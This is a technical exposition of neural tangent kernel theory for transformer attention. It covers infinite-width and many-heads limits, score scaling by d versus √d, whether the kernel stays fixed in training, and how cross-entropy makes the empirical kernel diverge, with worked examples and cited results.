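The score sᵢⱼ is large when the query at position i points in the same direction as the key at position j. The softmax in the second formula turns the scores of position i into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The output zᵢ is the weighted average of all values. A multi-head layer runs H heads in parallel, each performing this computation with its own matrices. It then stacks their outputs and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O.

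Attention mixes positions within an input but not across inputs, so unlike batch normalisation, it does not violate the third assumption of the kernel description. The problem is with the first assumption, that the kernel at initialisation has a deterministic limit.

### Scores that stay random

Suppose the weights are initialised as independent Gaussians with variance 1/m, and the coordinates of each xᵢ have mean square 1. The entries of the queries and keys are then standard Gaussians, and qᵢ · kⱼ is a sum of d products, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing by √d gives the score a variance of 1 for every d, so it does not converge to a constant as the layer gets wider.

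The activations of an ordinary wide layer are random too, but this causes no problem because the kernel depends only on averages over all m of them, which converge as the width m grows. An attention head has only T² scores, however wide the network is, and the same attention weight multiplies every coordinate of a value vector. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) points out that the output coordinates therefore stay statistically dependent even at infinite width.

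The usual proof, given in general form in *Tensor Programs I* (2019), fails here. Given the earlier activations, the output of a random network is Gaussian, and the proof shows that its covariance converges to a deterministic matrix. With attention, the covariance contains the attention weights, so it stays random and the output is Gaussian only conditional on the scores.

Two tokens and one head are enough to show the effect. Let the average product of the coordinates of x₁ and x₂ be 0. The output at position 1 is a v₁ + (1 − a) v₂, where a = 1/(1 + exp(−D)) and D = s₁₁ − s₁₂ is Gaussian with variance 2. Given a, every output coordinate is Gaussian with variance

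V = a² + (1 − a)².

If D = 0, then a = 0.5 and V = 0.5. If D = 2, then a = 0.88 and V = 0.79. Over random draws of the weights, V has a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.13.

If a final layer computes f = (1/√m) Σ uₐ zₐ from the m coordinates of this output, the gradient of f with respect to u is z/√m, so the layer contributes ‖z‖²/m to the tangent kernel of the input with itself. By the law of large numbers, this contribution converges to V as m grows. But V depends on the draw of the query and key matrices, so two infinitely wide networks with the same architecture and input can have contributions of 0.5 and 0.79.

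This is hard to see in a single output coordinate, whose fourth moment is only 4% above that of a Gaussian with the same variance. The squares of two coordinates have a correlation of only 0.02, but every pair has this correlation, so averaging over more coordinates never removes it.

### Dividing by d instead of √d

Yang's theorem giving batch-normalised networks a deterministic kernel at initialisation also covers attention, but with scores divided by d. The scores then have variance 1/d, which goes to zero as d grows, so all attention weights converge to 1/T. In the two-token example, a and V are both exactly 0.5 in the limit.

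The limit exists because attention no longer distinguishes between positions. Hron and colleagues show that the kernel becomes that of global average pooling. They avoid this by initialising with W_Q = W_K. Each score then converges to the average product of the coordinates of xᵢ and xⱼ. In the example, this average is 1 for a token with itself and 0 for a token with the other token, which gives a = 0.73 and V = 0.61. The transformer for which Yang computed a kernel is similar in that one vector serves as query, key and value.

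Even with this repair, the division by d has a cost. Let A and A′ be the limiting matrices of attention weights for two inputs. Let C(i, j) be the average product of coordinates between position i of the first input and position j of the second, and Θ(i, j) the tangent kernel of the layers below. For one attention layer, Hron and colleagues obtain

C_out = A C A′ᵀ and Θ_out = 2 C_out + A Θ A′ᵀ.

The factor 2 comes from training the value and output matrices. The query and key matrices contribute nothing to the limiting kernel.

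Deterministic attention weights also limit which kernels a layer can have. Hron and colleagues prove that under this scaling no initial distribution for the queries and keys reproduces the kernel of a convolution. A convolution's kernel compares the left neighbour of one pixel with the left neighbour of another, and right with right, but never left with right. With deterministic attention weights, the kernel contains products of the two pixels' weights, so if the left-left and right-right terms are both nonzero, the left-right term must be nonzero too. Random weights avoid this because one head can attend to the left and another to the right.

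Dividing attention scores by d does simplify the theory. In *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026) bound the distance between the outputs of a finite random network and their Gaussian limit. For attention with this scaling, the error is of order 1/√m, provided the limiting Gaussian variables are linearly independent. They note that scores divided by √d have Gaussian limits instead of deterministic ones and would need a different proof.

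There is also a reason beyond convenience to divide by d. *Tensor Programs I* explains that dividing by √d keeps the scores finite only if the products of query and key entries average to zero. Otherwise, the scores grow without bound as the layer widens. Independent initial matrices satisfy this condition, but training can correlate queries with keys.

### Infinitely many heads

The other way to remove the randomness is to average over many heads. Each head has its own query and key matrices, so its scores are independent of those in other heads. If the entries of W_O are initialised with variance 1/(Hd), where d is also the length of the value vectors, the variance of an output coordinate is the average of V over the H heads. In the two-token example, the standard deviation of this average falls from 0.13 with one head to 0.045 with eight and 0.013 with 96.

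Hron and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They let the width, the head size and the number of heads go to infinity together, keep the division by √d, and assume an activation that grows at most linearly. The scores converge to Gaussian variables that are independent between heads. Within a head, the covariance of the score between positions i and p of one input and the score between positions j and r of another is C(i, j) C(p, r). The layer's output converges to a Gaussian process, meaning that its values on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariance

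C_out(i, j) = Σₚ Σᵣ C(p, r) E[aᵢₚ(x) aⱼᵣ(x′)].

The attention weights remain random in every head, but only the expectation of their products enters the kernel. An experiment with random layers of width 1,000 illustrates the effect. The output of a single head clearly deviated from a Gaussian distribution, but the output of 100 heads did not.

For the two-token example, the different limits compare as follows.

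| Set-up at infinite width | Attention weight a | Output variance |
|---|---|---|
| Division by √d, one head | random | random, 0.64 ± 0.13 |
| Division by √d, eight heads | random in each head | random, 0.64 ± 0.045 |
| Division by √d, infinitely many heads | random in each head | 0.64 |
| Division by d | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Division by d, W_Q = W_K | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The expectation in the kernel formula has no closed form for the softmax. Hron and colleagues therefore drop the softmax and use the scores themselves as attention weights. The expectation is then C(i, j) C(p, r), and if S is the sum of all C(p, r)², the formulas become

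C_out(i, j) = S C(i, j)

Θ_out(i, j) = 4 C_out(i, j) + S Θ(i, j) + 2 C(i, j) Σₚ Σᵣ C(p, r) Θ(p, r).

The output is now linear in each of the four weight matrices, and each contributes C_out once to the tangent kernel. The remaining terms come from training the layers below, whose signals reach the output through the queries, keys and values. Queries and keys therefore contribute to the tangent kernel, which they do not under division by d. But C_out is just the incoming kernel C multiplied by one number for each pair of inputs, so attention retains little of its ability to move information between positions.

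In finite networks that Hron and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the softmax with the raw scores and adding layer normalisation improved accuracy. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) uses the theorem's Gaussian limit for the scores of infinitely wide transformers. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (2026) derives the many-heads limit for networks in which attention acts on the nodes of a graph.

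### Benchmarks of attention kernels

Hron and colleagues tested their kernels on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, with one attention layer on top of a stack of convolutions. To make position matter again, they added positional encodings, which are signals that depend only on a pixel's location and whose covariance decays with the distance between pixels. They call the result structured attention. A variant, residual attention, adds a shortcut connection around the layer. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

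| Layer after the convolutions | Kernel with only the last layer trained | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Global average pooling | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Local average pooling | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Structured attention | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Residual attention | 80.7 | 80.1 |

The gain over local pooling is at most 0.4 points, and attention in the usual sense probably did not produce it. The structured attention kernel used division by d, so it did not test the many-heads limit. In the residual kernel, a fixed matrix R, which depends only on the distances between pixels, replaces the attention weights. The best kernel in the table therefore smooths every image in the same way.

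The advantage was also small on text. In classifying 25,000 IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, structured attention reached 86.1%, against 85.8% for average pooling followed by fully connected layers and 85.0% for a linear model on the averaged word vectors. The best trained networks at the time reached 97.4%. Attention helped more with a smaller training set and cruder word vectors. The attention NTK scored 81.1%, compared with 74.9% for pooling with fully connected layers, but a convolutional NTK did nearly as well at 80.3%. None of these experiments compares an attention kernel with the finite transformer it is supposed to describe, so they do not measure how well the limit approximates a trained model.

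### A limit with finitely many heads

Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, keep both the division by √d and a fixed number of heads, and they accept that the limit is not Gaussian. In their theorem all weight matrices have size m by m, so the head size equals the width. As m grows, the scores converge to jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero and the same covariance as in the many-heads limit. The outputs converge to

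zᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ vⱼ⁽ʰ⁾,

where the attention weights are the softmax of the random limiting scores and the vⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ are Gaussian variables for the values after multiplication by W_O. Sakai and colleagues call this a hierarchical Gaussian distribution. One first draws the scores and then draws a Gaussian output whose covariance depends on them.

The theorem shows that scores and values become independent, even though both come from the same vectors xᵢ. The average of a function over the m output coordinates then converges in distribution to the expectation of that function given the scores, which is a random variable. In the two-token example, this random variable is V for the square function.

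The proof assumes that the vectors entering the attention layer come from an ordinary wide network whose own averages converge. These vectors must also be bounded functions of Gaussian variables, although Sakai and colleagues remark that this condition can be relaxed. The functions involved may grow at most polynomially, and their slopes must obey a similar bound. The query and key matrices must be separate and may not appear anywhere else in the network.

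They tested the prediction by drawing 50,000 random layers at a time, with four uncorrelated tokens. With two heads, the distribution of an output coordinate moved steadily closer to its predicted limit as the width rose from 16 to 1,024. At width 256, the prediction matched the simulated distribution with one head and with 256 heads. At that width, scores divided by the width were already tightly concentrated around zero, while scores divided by its square root remained spread out.

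These comparisons test the shape of each output coordinate's distribution separately. They do not test the dependence between coordinates that makes the kernel random. The evidence for that dependence is the theorem.

### How real transformers grow

Sakai and colleagues object to the many-heads limit because practical models have only 1 to 128 heads, far fewer than the width. But a limit is useful if the error is small at realistic sizes and shrinks as models grow, and the number of heads tends to grow. They report that the original transformer had eight heads of size 64 and that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, has 96 heads of size 128. Researchers who study scaling also add heads as they widen models. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the width of a series of language models increases from 384 to 3,072 and the number of heads from 4 to 32, so the width per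 head stays at 96.

The two-token example gives a rough estimate of the error. The standard deviation of V is 20% of its mean, so averaging over H heads leaves a relative error of about 20%/√H, or 7% for the original transformer and 2% for GPT-3. The average of the squares of m independent Gaussian coordinates has a relative error of √(2/m), which is 6% at width 512 and 1.3% at GPT-3's width of 12,288. Both errors shrink as 1/√m if the head size is fixed. So at least at initialisation and in this simple case, the randomness of the scores is comparable to the ordinary finite-width noise that every kernel limit omits.

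The theorem of Hron and colleagues does not quite describe this kind of growth either because, as *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) notes, it assumes that the head size goes to infinity along with the number of heads. At a fixed head size of 64 or 128, the scores are only approximately Gaussian, which changes the expectation in the kernel formula. But averaging over independent heads works for any distribution of scores, so the kernel should still have a deterministic limit.

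A simulation by Sakai and colleagues supports this reading and shows how flexible their own limit is. They fixed the head size at 64 and compared one, four and 16 heads at widths 64, 256 and 1,024. Their predicted distribution, computed separately for each number of heads, closely matched the simulated one, although the theorem does not cover matrices of these shapes. The hierarchical limit is more accurate for a model with few heads, and it approaches the Gaussian limit as heads are added. The many-heads limit therefore seems the better starting point for a kernel model of a large transformer.

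When a model widens at a fixed head size d, dividing the attention scores by d instead of √d changes them only by a constant factor, and they no longer vanish with width. For a head size of 128, the factor is about 11, and dividing by d gives initial scores a standard deviation of 0.09, so attention starts nearly uniform. The constant can still matter in practice. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) reports that in μP models, dividing by √d gave worse results than dividing by d, and the best learning rate no longer transferred from a narrow model to wider ones. Transfer returned when the experiments used higher numerical precision and averaged over three runs.

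All the limits so far keep the number of positions T fixed, although language models process long texts. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let T grow in proportion to the widths while the number of heads stays fixed. They subtract the uniform average from the attention weights and prove that the remainder can be replaced by a multiple of the scores plus independent Gaussian noise, without changing the limiting distribution of the output's singular values. With the usual scaling, the scores account for 58% of the remainder's variance and the noise for 42%. Under their conditions, the distribution of singular values is deterministic even with one head, because a long text has enough scores to average over. But their theorem assumes that the vectors at different positions are perpendicular, and it describes the output on a single input, whereas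 a tangent kernel compares gradients on two inputs.

The theorem of Sakai and colleagues also does not establish a tangent kernel, since it covers only the outputs of one attention layer at initialisation, without gradients or training. They describe an extension to several layers as challenging. The difficulty is that the theorem requires the averages that enter an attention layer to converge to fixed numbers, but after one layer with finitely many heads, the averages over coordinates are random. A second layer would thus need a limit conditional on the scores of the first. Even with such a theorem, a transformer with finitely many heads would have a different tangent kernel, with its own spectrum, for every draw of the initial weights.

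## Attention during training: does the kernel stay fixed?

Even if an attention network has a deterministic kernel at initialisation, that kernel describes training only if it stays fixed. Two published results seem to conflict, but neither directly answers whether the kernel keeps its initial value. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) argues that a simplified form of attention would need more than 10²⁴ units to behave like its kernel. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel of a vision transformer settles within the first quarter of training.

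### Attention between training examples

The network of Minoza and colleagues has two stages. Let X be the matrix whose N rows are the training inputs, each scaled to length 1. The first stage replaces X by X Xᵀ X. Row i of this product is

Σₖ (xᵢ · xₖ) xₖ,

a sum of all training inputs weighted by their similarity to xᵢ. This is attention with the raw scores in place of the softmax, and with identity matrices for the queries, keys and values. The second stage rescales the rows to length 1 again and passes them to a two-layer ReLU network of width m. Only the hidden weights of this network train.

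Let G = X Xᵀ be the matrix of inner products between the inputs. After the first stage and before the rescaling, the inner products form the matrix

(X Xᵀ X)(X Xᵀ X)ᵀ = G³,

which has the same eigenvectors as G and the cubes of its eigenvalues. The condition number ρ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue, therefore becomes ρ³. Minoza and colleagues conclude that the empirical NTK comes within a relative error ε of its limit only at a width of order

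ρ⁶ N log N / ε².

They measured ρ at about 1,200 for MNIST and 8,700 for CIFAR-10. With ε = 1, the formula gives a width of 2 × 10²⁴ units for MNIST and 2 × 10²⁹ for CIFAR-10. They put the largest practical width at about 10⁵.

In this construction, whole images attend to one another, whereas attention in a transformer mixes the positions of a single input. The construction still satisfies the assumption that the network treats inputs separately, because X stays fixed at the training set even when the network classifies a new image. Row i of the product is the matrix XᵀX applied to xᵢ, so the first stage multiplies every image by the same fixed matrix, which stretches it along the directions in which the training data are largest. If the rows of X were the tokens of one input, this matrix would differ from input to input, and the output would be a cubic function of the input.

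The part that trains is an ordinary two-layer ReLU network on stretched images. Minoza and colleagues prove that it has a limiting NTK, which is the usual ReLU kernel evaluated on those images. The attention stage has no weights for gradients to change, although they suggest that gradients passing through it make the kernel evolve. For a fixed dataset, nothing in the attention stage prevents the network from approaching its kernel as it widens, but how wide it has to be is an open question.

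### What the width requirement proves

The proof combines two inequalities. The first bounds the difference between the empirical NTK at initialisation and its limit. The kernel is an average over m independent units, so by a matrix version of Bernstein's inequality, the difference is at most of order λ³√(N log N / m), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G. The second inequality is that the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel is at least half the smallest eigenvalue of G³. If the width m is large enough, the first bound is a small fraction of the second, and the limit approximates the empirical kernel well.

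This argument can show that a width is sufficient, but showing that a smaller width fails would take a lower bound on the difference between the kernels. Minoza and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the condition is only sufficient and that no matching lower bound exists. They also remark that the same reasoning gives a width of order ρ² N log N for the ReLU network on unprocessed images. For MNIST that is almost 10¹², also far beyond anything practical, yet they use this network as their example of one that converges.

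An example with two training inputs shows how loose the formula in the proof is. If the inputs have length 1 and inner product 0.8, their Gram matrix G has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, and so a condition number of ρ = 9. The attention stage raises the condition number to 729 and shrinks the angle between the inputs from 37 degrees to 4. For a relative error of 10%, the formula, 4ρ⁶ N log N / ε², requires 295 million units.

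A direct calculation for this example, with the rows rescaled, gives a limiting kernel with eigenvalues 0.987 and 0.013. Their ratio is 75 instead of 729 because a ReLU network separates nearby inputs better than their inner product does. The kernel's typical random deviation falls to 10% of the smaller eigenvalue at about 570,000 units, some 500 times fewer than the formula requires. This criterion is still strict, because it requires the large eigenvalue to be accurate to about 0.1%. About 3,300 units are enough to get the small eigenvalue itself right to within 10%.

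A further problem is that the real datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, have more images than input dimensions, so G³ has zero eigenvalues and the second inequality gives a lower bound of zero. Minoza and colleagues use the smallest positive eigenvalue instead, but the inequality does not hold for it. With the one-dimensional inputs 1 and −1, their bound would be 4, but the limiting kernel is twice the identity matrix, so its smallest eigenvalue is 2. As it stands, the proof does not show that 10²⁴ units would suffice for MNIST, let alone that they are necessary.

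The theorem concerns the kernel at initialisation. A large random deviation at initialisation would give each network a different kernel, but that kernel could still stay fixed during training.

### Trained projections and the softmax

Minoza and colleagues extend their result to what they call trainable query, key and value matrices by replacing G with X W_K W_Kᵀ Xᵀ in the width formula. The proof in the appendix shows only that the transformed inner products keep their general form, a sum over pairs of training examples, and gives no new bound on the width. In discussing limitations, they state that the argument assumes projections that are fixed or trained independently of the attention map. If the projections train together with the rest of the network, the analysis would need a separate proof of lazy training. They also say that the bound applies to each head separately, and that layer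 normalisation might weaken it by reducing the spread of the eigenvalues.

Restoring the softmax instead gave all images practically the same representation, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 between pairs. For 784-pixel inputs of length 1, the scores after division by √784 lie between −0.036 and 0.036, so the attention weights are almost equal and every image turns into the average training image. The resulting kernel has rank one. It agreed with its limit at every width, but it can't distinguish one image from another.

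The linearised version avoids this collapse because it omits the term that produces the average image. For small scores, exp(s) is about 1 + s, and the linearised map drops the 1 and keeps only the part from s. Because the 1 contributes the dominant part, the linearised map is a poor stand-in for softmax attention in this set-up.

### Distance from the limit

Minoza and colleagues also trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and measured the distance between each network's predictions and those of the infinite-width kernel model.

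| Dataset and network | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU only | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, with linearised attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU only | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with linearised attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The distance between a network and its kernel model falls with width for the plain networks and mostly rises for those with attention. Minoza and colleagues take this as a sign of feature learning. But in five of the six comparisons, the network with attention is closer to its kernel model than the plain one is. On MNIST, the plain network's distance falls by 13% as its width grows 256-fold, whereas an error proportional to 1/√m would have fallen by about 94%.

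The training set-up may explain some of this. The ten-class networks were trained with cross-entropy, whereas the kernel model appears to be ridge regression, which uses squared loss. Two models with different losses need not agree at any width. The networks were also trained with Adam at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. Because Adam's step size hardly depends on the gradient's size, the change in the output per step grows roughly as √m when the output scale is 1/√m. Both problems make the distances a poor test of convergence to the kernel, but they don't explain why the two trends differ, because they affect the plain networks too.

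A more direct comparison in the appendix suggests the opposite, because the kernel distance between the finite network's NTK and its limit fell gradually with width for both linearised attention and the plain network. Minoza and colleagues reconcile the two results by saying that the eigenvectors converge while the eigenvalues stay amplified. But both kernels use the same transformed inputs, so the attention stage amplifies the eigenvalues of both, which can't explain a difference between the kernels.

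### Influence scores that change sign

The influence of a training example on a test prediction is how much the test error would change if the model were retrained without that example. Kernel regression gives a formula for this that needs no retraining, and several methods for auditing training data rely on similar approximations. Minoza and colleagues selected the 10% of examples with the highest influence, meaning those that helped most. They then changed these images adversarially, by at most 0.03 per pixel, and counted how many influence scores changed sign. They call the scores' tendency to change sign "influence malleability". The table gives the percentage of scores that changed sign under their main attack, projected gradient descent, which searches in 40 small steps for the most damaging change.

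| Task | ReLU only | With linearised attention |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten classes | 3.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST, two classes | 8.4 | 41.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15.0 | 31.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 3.1 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-10, cars and planes | 15.5 | 14.0 |

With attention, the rate is two to nine times higher in every task except the last. They attribute the exception to a lower condition number for images of cars and planes, but do not give its value.

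These rates show that the kernel is sensitive to the data, not that it changes during training. The influence scores come from a formula of the form (K + λI)⁻¹ y, where K is the network's empirical NTK, λ a regularisation strength and y the targets. The formula treats K as fixed. If K's eigenvalues are very widely spread, small changes in the images can change the result greatly, even in an exact kernel model. High rates also occur without attention. After training on adversarial examples, the plain network reached 43.4% on MNIST, compared with 42.2% for the network with attention.

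The appendix also estimates that about 1,600 units are enough to measure malleability to within 5% of its infinite-width value for linearised attention. This is hard to reconcile with the 10²⁴ units required for the kernel from which malleability follows. In either case, an influence score that changes sign after a barely visible change to the image is weak evidence that an example is harmful or useful.

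### A kernel that settles

Zhang and colleagues computed the empirical NTK of a vision transformer trained for 800 epochs with AdamW to reconstruct hidden parts of images. They measured it on ten fixed training examples at various points in the run and compared it with what they call the canonical kernel. The difference fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. Pictures of the ten by ten matrix show a clear pattern at epoch 139, and the matrices from epoch 219 to epoch 799 look almost identical.

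In their theory, the canonical kernel is the one that the empirical NTK approaches late in training, so the measurement tracks how far the current kernel is from that late kernel. The sharp early fall means that the kernel changed a great deal from its initial form. A kernel model built at initialisation would have used the wrong kernel for almost the entire run. A model built at epoch 219 might do much better, consistent with Fort and colleagues' results from linearising convolutional networks after the early phase of training.

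The learning-rate schedule does not seem to explain why the kernel settles. The rate rose for 40 epochs and then followed a cosine curve down to a hundredth of its peak, but at epoch 219 it was still at about 87% of the peak. The choice of time axis is a more likely explanation, as in the dispute between Vyas and colleagues and Fort and colleagues. A kernel that drifted steadily in logarithmic time from epoch 1 to epoch 800 would also seem to settle early, with half its path covered by epoch 28 and four fifths by epoch 210. The kernel was also measured on only ten examples, which give 55 distinct values, so it could still have been changing in ways that matter for other images.

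Zhang and colleagues also try to prove that the empirical NTK converges to the canonical kernel, but the proof does not work. They equate the network's true evolution with gradient descent under a single fixed kernel, up to a small remainder, then let the loss gradients go to zero and conclude that the two kernels must agree. Each kernel appears in the equation only multiplied by those gradients, so both sides go to zero whatever the kernels are. The measurement is therefore the only evidence that the kernel settles.

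### Heads that become identical

An infinitely large transformer can learn with a fixed tangent kernel if its output is scaled suitably, so attention does not by itself force the kernel to move. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) analyses training by stochastic gradient descent using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces many interacting units by their averages. The paper scales the output as in muP, so the hidden features, and with them the tangent kernel, move even in the infinite limit, by an amount that depends on a constant γ₀. Every change in the features is proportional to γ₀, while the output is divided by it. As γ₀ goes to zero, the network still learns but its features stop moving, which is the kernel regime.

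Attention also raises the question of whether different heads learn different things. Suppose first that the head size d grows while the number of heads H stays fixed. With scores divided by d, every head starts with uniform attention. The averages that drive learning are also the same in every head, so the heads do learn, but all in the same way, and a layer with many heads computes only what a single head could.

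Dividing by √d keeps the initial scores random but does not give a stable way to avoid this collapse. Bordelon and colleagues rescale the query and key matrices so that training still changes the scores by an order-one amount, even though each entry of a query or key moves by only about 1/√d. To keep the queries and keys at order one under this rescaling, the entries of the matrices have to grow as √d. This causes no problem in the forward pass, but the gradient signals pass back through the same matrices and diverge after two or more steps. Smaller initial matrices prevent the divergence, but then the initial scores vanish again. A stable limit of infinite head size under stochastic gradient descent therefore requires division by d, which makes the heads identical.

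The alternative is to fix d and let the number of heads grow. Hron and colleagues showed that at initialisation this gives a fixed distribution of scores over the heads. Bordelon and colleagues find that a distribution still describes the heads throughout training, although training changes it. Each head follows its own random path, independently of the others, but averages over all heads are deterministic, and so are the network's outputs. This holds for either way of dividing the scores.

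Depth adds another choice of scale. In a transformer with L layers, a multiplier must shrink each block's contribution to the residual stream as L grows. With a multiplier of 1/√L, the weights inside each block stay fixed in the limit of infinite depth, although the residual stream still changes by an order-one amount because many tiny weight changes add up. With 1/L, the attention weights can learn, but the contribution of the randomly initialised blocks disappears, which leaves the initial kernel with less structure.

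| What grows | Scores at initialisation | Heads during training |
|---|---|---|
| Head size, division by d | zero | learn, but all identically |
| Head size, division by √d | random | no stable limit |
| Number of heads, either division | random | learn differently |
| Head size and depth, division by d, blocks scaled by 1/√L | zero | attention stays uniform |

In the last case, the network learns features while every attention layer only averages over positions, so a kernel that changes during training does not prove that attention has learned anything.

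### Trained transformers of different sizes

Experiments with finite models agree with much of this. Bordelon and colleagues trained vision transformers of increasing head size d for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5m, a set of generated images. The variance of the attention scores between heads fell as 1/d² when the scores were divided by d, but did not fall when they were divided by √d. The networks with √d still trained without trouble at these sizes, although they have no stable limit.

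Another experiment compared transformers of different sizes before and after one training pass through the same dataset. It measured the inner products between the final hidden representations of pairs of images, which are one ingredient of the tangent kernel. The matrices of these inner products were quite different for networks with 4 and 64 layers before training, but similar afterwards. This is the reverse of the kernel regime, where the initial kernel determines the outcome.

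They also trained small language models for 10,000 steps with Adam, starting from four layers and eight heads of size 8, and enlarged one dimension at a time. Adding layers helped little. Adding heads helped about equally whether the attention scores were divided by √d or by d. Increasing the head size helped much more with √d than with d, as one would expect if identical heads waste capacity. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* had found that d worked better. The rescaled query and key matrices or the small size of the models trained here may explain the difference.

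The theory covers gradient descent exactly but Adam only through rough scaling arguments. It also holds the number of training steps fixed while the model grows, whereas developers usually train larger language models for longer. In the vision experiments, models with H heads approached the infinite limit at the predicted rate early in training, with a squared error proportional to 1/H. Later in training, convergence to the limit was slower, so the limit describes the beginning of a run better than its end.

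## Cross-entropy: growing logits and the loss of a fixed kernel

Cross-entropy is the sum of −y log p over the classes, where y is the target and p the probability that the softmax computes from the logits f. Most targets are one-hot, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. As the loss gradient is p − y, the output equation with a fixed kernel becomes

df/dt = −K (p − y).

Squared loss gives the same equation with f in place of p. The difference matters because p is not linear in f, and because no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1.

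### Modes that no longer decouple

Let e be the vector of errors p − y on the whole training set. By the chain rule, the errors change at the rate

de/dt = −H K e,

where H has one block diag(p) − ppᵀ for each training example and zeros elsewhere. H is the softmax Hessian, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Under squared loss H is the identity, and each eigenvector of K decays on its own. Under cross-entropy, the rates at any moment are the eigenvalues of HK, and H changes along with the predictions. Two classes need only one logit per example, and the block is then the number p(1 − p). It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99.

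In the two-point example, K has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1. While both probabilities are 0.5, the decay rates are a quarter of the eigenvalues, 2.5 and 0.025, and the modes are still the common mode (1, 1) and the difference mode (1, −1). If the first probability reaches 0.99 while the second is still 0.5, the rates drop to 1.31 and 0.0019. An error of (1, 1) then shrinks at the rate (0.099, 2.5), so it barely changes on the first example and falls quickly on the second. An error that began in the common mode soon has a large component in the difference mode, and neither mode decays as a separate exponential.

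Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, solve a case that shows how much of the spectral picture survives. Their model is linear in fixed features, so its kernel never moves. There are C classes. In the simplest version all inputs of a class are the same unit vector, perpendicular to those of the other classes, and class i makes up a share π of the data. The probability of the correct class then obeys

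dp/dt = C/(C − 1) · π p (1 − p)².

Training still learns the classes from most to least frequent, just as it learns large eigenvalues first under squared loss, but the time course is different. The table gives the time for the error on a class to fall to a given level, in units of 1/π and for 1,000 classes. For squared loss, where the outputs are not probabilities, the error is the distance between the correct class's output and 1.

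| Remaining error | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 7.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,012 |

Training slows near the end because of the factor (1 − p)². One power of 1 − p is the shrinking error signal, and the other comes from the softmax Hessian. Once the model has learned every class, the total loss falls as C/t instead of exponentially. When inputs within a class vary by noise of size σ, the analysis by Tsiolis and colleagues covers only times up to order 1/σ.

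### Logits that keep growing

A single training example with label 1 shows what cross-entropy does to the parameters. Let k be the kernel value of the example with itself, and let its logit f start at 0. Then

df/dt = k (1 − p) = k / (1 + e^f),

which integrates to

f + e^f = kt + 1.

For large t, the logit is about log(kt) and the loss is about 1/(kt). The logit reaches 4.6 at kt = 100 and grows by another 4.6 each time t increases by a factor of 100. Under squared loss, the output would come within 1% of its target at kt = 4.6 and stay there.

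In the linearised network, raising the logit by f requires the parameters to travel a distance of f/√k, so this distance also grows without bound. The proofs that the kernel stays nearly fixed apply only within a ball around the initial parameters, where small curvature times a bounded distance gives a small change in the kernel. Training with squared loss keeps the parameters in such a ball forever, but training with cross-entropy on one-hot targets eventually moves them out of it if the loss goes to zero.

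### Why the kernel has to move

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, turn this into a theorem. It covers fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any finite width, trained by gradient flow on two classes. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting NTK on the N training examples. Then for some pair of inputs, the largest difference over time between the empirical and the limiting kernel is at least

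λ₀ / (2N²).

The bound does not depend on the width.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the kernel stays closer to its limit than this for every pair of training examples and at all times. The N² differences then add up to at most λ₀/2, so the smallest eigenvalue of Kₜ never falls below λ₀/2. Next, let u be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label of an example, and let V be the sum of −ln(1 − u) over the examples. The proof sketch in the paper leaves out the minus sign, which would make V negative, but the full proof in the appendix has it. With the sign in place, 1 − u is the probability of the correct label, so V is the training loss itself. It falls at the rate

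dV/dt = −eᵀ Kₜ e ≤ −(λ₀/2) ‖e‖².

If V levelled off above zero, the errors would stay above some positive size, so V would keep falling at least at a constant rate and eventually become negative. V therefore goes to zero, and every logit goes to plus or minus infinity.

A logit is the product of the output weights and the activations of the last hidden layer, so if the logits grow without bound, at least one of these must too. Both appear in the kernel as gradients. The activations are the gradient with respect to the output weights, and the output weights of the active units are, up to a constant, the gradient with respect to the last hidden biases. The kernel value of some example with itself therefore grows without bound, which contradicts the assumption that it stays near its limit.

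In the two-point example, the theorem's bound λ₀/(2N²) is only 0.0125, a quarter of a percent of the diagonal value 5.05. The smallest eigenvalue can change by at most N times the largest change in any entry, so the same argument gives the stronger bound λ₀/N, or 0.05. The last step of the proof is more informative than either bound. It needs only that the logits diverge, so any run that drives the loss to zero also makes the kernel unbounded.

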